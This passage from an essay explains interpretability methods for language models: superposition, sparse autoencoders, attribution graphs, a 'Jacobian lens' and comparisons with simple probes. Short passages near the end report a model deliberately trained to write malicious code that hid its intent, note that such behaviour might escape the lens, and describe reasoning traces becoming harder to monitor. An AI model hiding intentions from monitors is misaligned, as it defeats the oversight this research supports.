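French = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87).

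To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching part of the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with 0. For a French novel, the network stores (1, 0). The totals are 1 for French and −0.5 for both law and code, so the final readings are 1, 0 and 0, which are all correct. For a French contract, the network adds the French and law directions and stores (0.5, 0.87). The readings are now about 0.5 for French and law, which should both be 1, and 0 for code. If French contracts are rare in the training data, these errors raise the network's average error only slightly, and the network can represent a third feature.

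An analyst who looks only at the first number will see it respond to French, law and code, so it has no meaning of its own, even though each of the three directions does. A network with thousands of numbers instead of two has room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, consider superposition an expected result of training densely connected networks that have more to represent than they have room for. They partly blame graphics chips, which exchange huge amounts of data quickly and so encourage designs in which everything connects to everything else. They propose hardware with slower connections and more capable individual nodes, but support the idea mainly by analogy with GAMs and decision trees.

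Superposition creates a conflict between transparency and the amount that a network of a given size can store. Like the compression argument, it explains why a network becomes hard to read when training pushes it to use limited space efficiently. But the conflict depends on the network's size, since a larger network could in principle store the same features without overlap. Networks trained to be sparse reduce this overlap, but they require much more computation.

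### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the overlapping directions in a network that has already finished training. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the first one's internal values h from a long list of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction of fixed length, and each f states how active that feature is, with zero as the minimum. The number of features m is much larger than the number of values in h. Training adjusts the directions and the rule that computes each f in order to reduce

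‖h − (f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ).

The first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds h. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active for any one piece of text. In the example with French, law and code, a successful autoencoder would recover the three directions and give a French contract the values 1, 1 and 0.

The analyst has to choose λ. A higher value leaves fewer active features, which are usually easier to name, but makes the rebuilt values less accurate. The tool therefore has its own trade-off between readability and accuracy, although λ does not change the network under inspection.

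Researchers often have another language model name the features, as Korznikov and colleagues did with neurons. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from 2024. One of them responds to literal or figurative hedging. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

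Some features affect what the model does. Artificially strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model keep bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But a list of features doesn't show how the model computes one feature from others.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to show these steps. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, explains how to draw them for a single prompt. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer of neurons does. Its sparse features read the layer's input and help predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

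Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two ways to use the transcoder. In a full replacement model, the transcoder replaces the neurons, and its errors can add up from layer to layer. In a local replacement model, the analyst adds the errors back in, so the output exactly matches the original on the given prompt. If the analyst also holds the attention pattern fixed, one feature's effect on another is a simple multiplication. The graph shows the active features as points and these effects as arrows, and the analyst removes the weak ones.

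When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. These combine with features for capitals to produce the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model apparently identifies the state as an intermediate step instead of retrieving a memorised answer.

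Another graph shows how a model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it did this, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. A model's account of its own reasoning is only a post-hoc explanation in Lipton's sense, and a graph can correct it.

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that the published examples were the successes. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt and leaves out some of what happens inside the model. Other groups can use the method, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire later published joint replications and extensions.

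A graph can also predict the right output but misrepresent how the model computed it. Suppose that feature A activates B in one layer and B activates C in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can skip B and let A contribute directly to the later layer. This produces the same result with one fewer active feature, so the penalty on activity favors the shortcut. In a toy network with known circuits, transcoders did rewrite several-step computations in this way, and there is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. This error is serious for anyone who wants to know whether a model reasoned in steps.

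### Reading the words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a newer method that identifies only the internal values a model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the internal values alters what the model is likely to write, now or later in the text. They averaged these measurements over 1,000 prompts to remove effects that depend on one particular context. This gives one matrix per layer, called the Jacobian lens, which translates the values at any point into a ranked list of words.

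In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. It wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer", and when the researchers replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

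Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part made up only 6–7% of the variation. Yet replacing it with the readable part of another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the much larger remainder. The lens seems to find the part that matters for what the model can report.

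This readable part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer's activity. The model can write fluent text without it, and much routine processing seems not to use it. The lens also misses concepts that need more than one word or word piece, shows little of use in the first third of the layers, and sometimes returns words that make no sense. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader still has to guess how the model has combined them.

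One purpose of the method is to find intentions that are absent from a model's output. In a model deliberately trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" at the start of responses to prompts on which the model behaved normally. The researchers do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve anything the lens can detect.

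Anthropic tested the method on its own models, so outside checks are important. It invited the commentaries collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now works at Google DeepMind. He replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms. In his terms, it finds variables but not algorithms, so it may show that a model has computed "nine" without showing how.

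### Simple baselines and more practical aims

If sparse autoencoders find the features that a network actually uses, those features should be useful in practical tools. In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested this on detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the network's internal values, was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests that were missing from its training data. A probe that could use only one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

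Other comparisons that year had similar results. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder features on 113 data sets under harder conditions, such as few training cases or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that asking models in the prompt to write about a chosen concept worked better than strengthening a feature.

These results suggest that current autoencoders don't recover a network's true units, but the tools can still be useful. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can reveal a concept that nobody was looking for. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

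In late 2025, Nanda and his colleagues argued from such results that researchers should stop trying to explain networks completely and instead test whether their methods help with tasks that resemble real safety problems. On this view, a partial tool that detects a dangerous model is more useful than an elegant explanation of a harmless circuit.

One critic on an internet forum calls this approach a trap. The critic argues that methods that look inside a network take many resources. If they have to compete with simple methods that don't look inside, only research that improves a score will survive, whether or not it shows how the network works. The critic's example is a natural-language autoencoder, which trains one language model to describe another's internal values in ordinary text. These descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace which values led to which statement. Gurnee and colleagues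 also warn that such descriptions may not reflect what is in the network.

The critic is right that a higher score isn't the same as understanding, which is what the trade-off between transparency and learning power is about. A monitor can catch most of a model's bad outputs without making the model transparent. But without practical tests, researchers can easily believe explanations that are merely plausible. They saw how much the autoencoders were missing only after comparing them with simple probes.

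### How far people can understand large networks

In 2017 a blogger who had experimented with neural networks in the early 1990s argued that "black box" was a misleading name for them, because any decision by a network is a long sum of weighted terms that anyone can print out. Networks are hard to understand mostly because they contain so much information, as a tax code does. A prisoner denied parole by a network could go through the terms and find that each was a more or less sensible factor.

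This may be true of a network whose inputs are a few named facts about a prisoner. But in a large language model, superposition means that most terms in the sum don't stand for anything a person would recognise. Amodei gives a much bleaker account, writing that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chose certain words or made a mistake. The admission carries weight because his company builds such models and can inspect them.

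The blogger's other point has held up better. People want an explanation of a concept to be complete, contain no arbitrary-looking numbers and fit in their working memory. No explanation of a complicated concept can meet all three demands, whatever tools researchers use. At best, researchers could make a large network decomposable, like an encyclopedia.

Amodei thought it very likely that within five to ten years, interpretability tools would diagnose problems in advanced models as reliably as a medical scan. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. He also said that models might advance faster than the tools.

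Researchers can now apply inspection tools to very large networks. The addition network of 2023 had fewer weights than a single layer of a modern language model, and three years later the Jacobian lens worked on commercial systems. Nanda found that ten short prompts were enough to compute a usable version of the lens. Larger models are not always harder to read. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to keep a concept in mind, the concept tended to show up in the lens more often in the larger ones. Better language models can also take over some of the work of naming features.

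There is no comparable progress towards complete explanations. Nobody has explained a whole language model the way Nanda and colleagues explained the addition network, and the shares known to have been explained are small: a few percent of the features in one model, a quarter of the prompts in another study, and at most a tenth of the variation in a third study. These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend, and no one has tracked a single measure of understanding from one generation of models to the next. The reasoning that models write out before answering may also be becoming a worse source of insight. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this reasoning had become harder to monitor in its model GPT-6 Astra. On this evidence, researchers are applying the tools to larger models but not yet explaining a larger share of what those models do.
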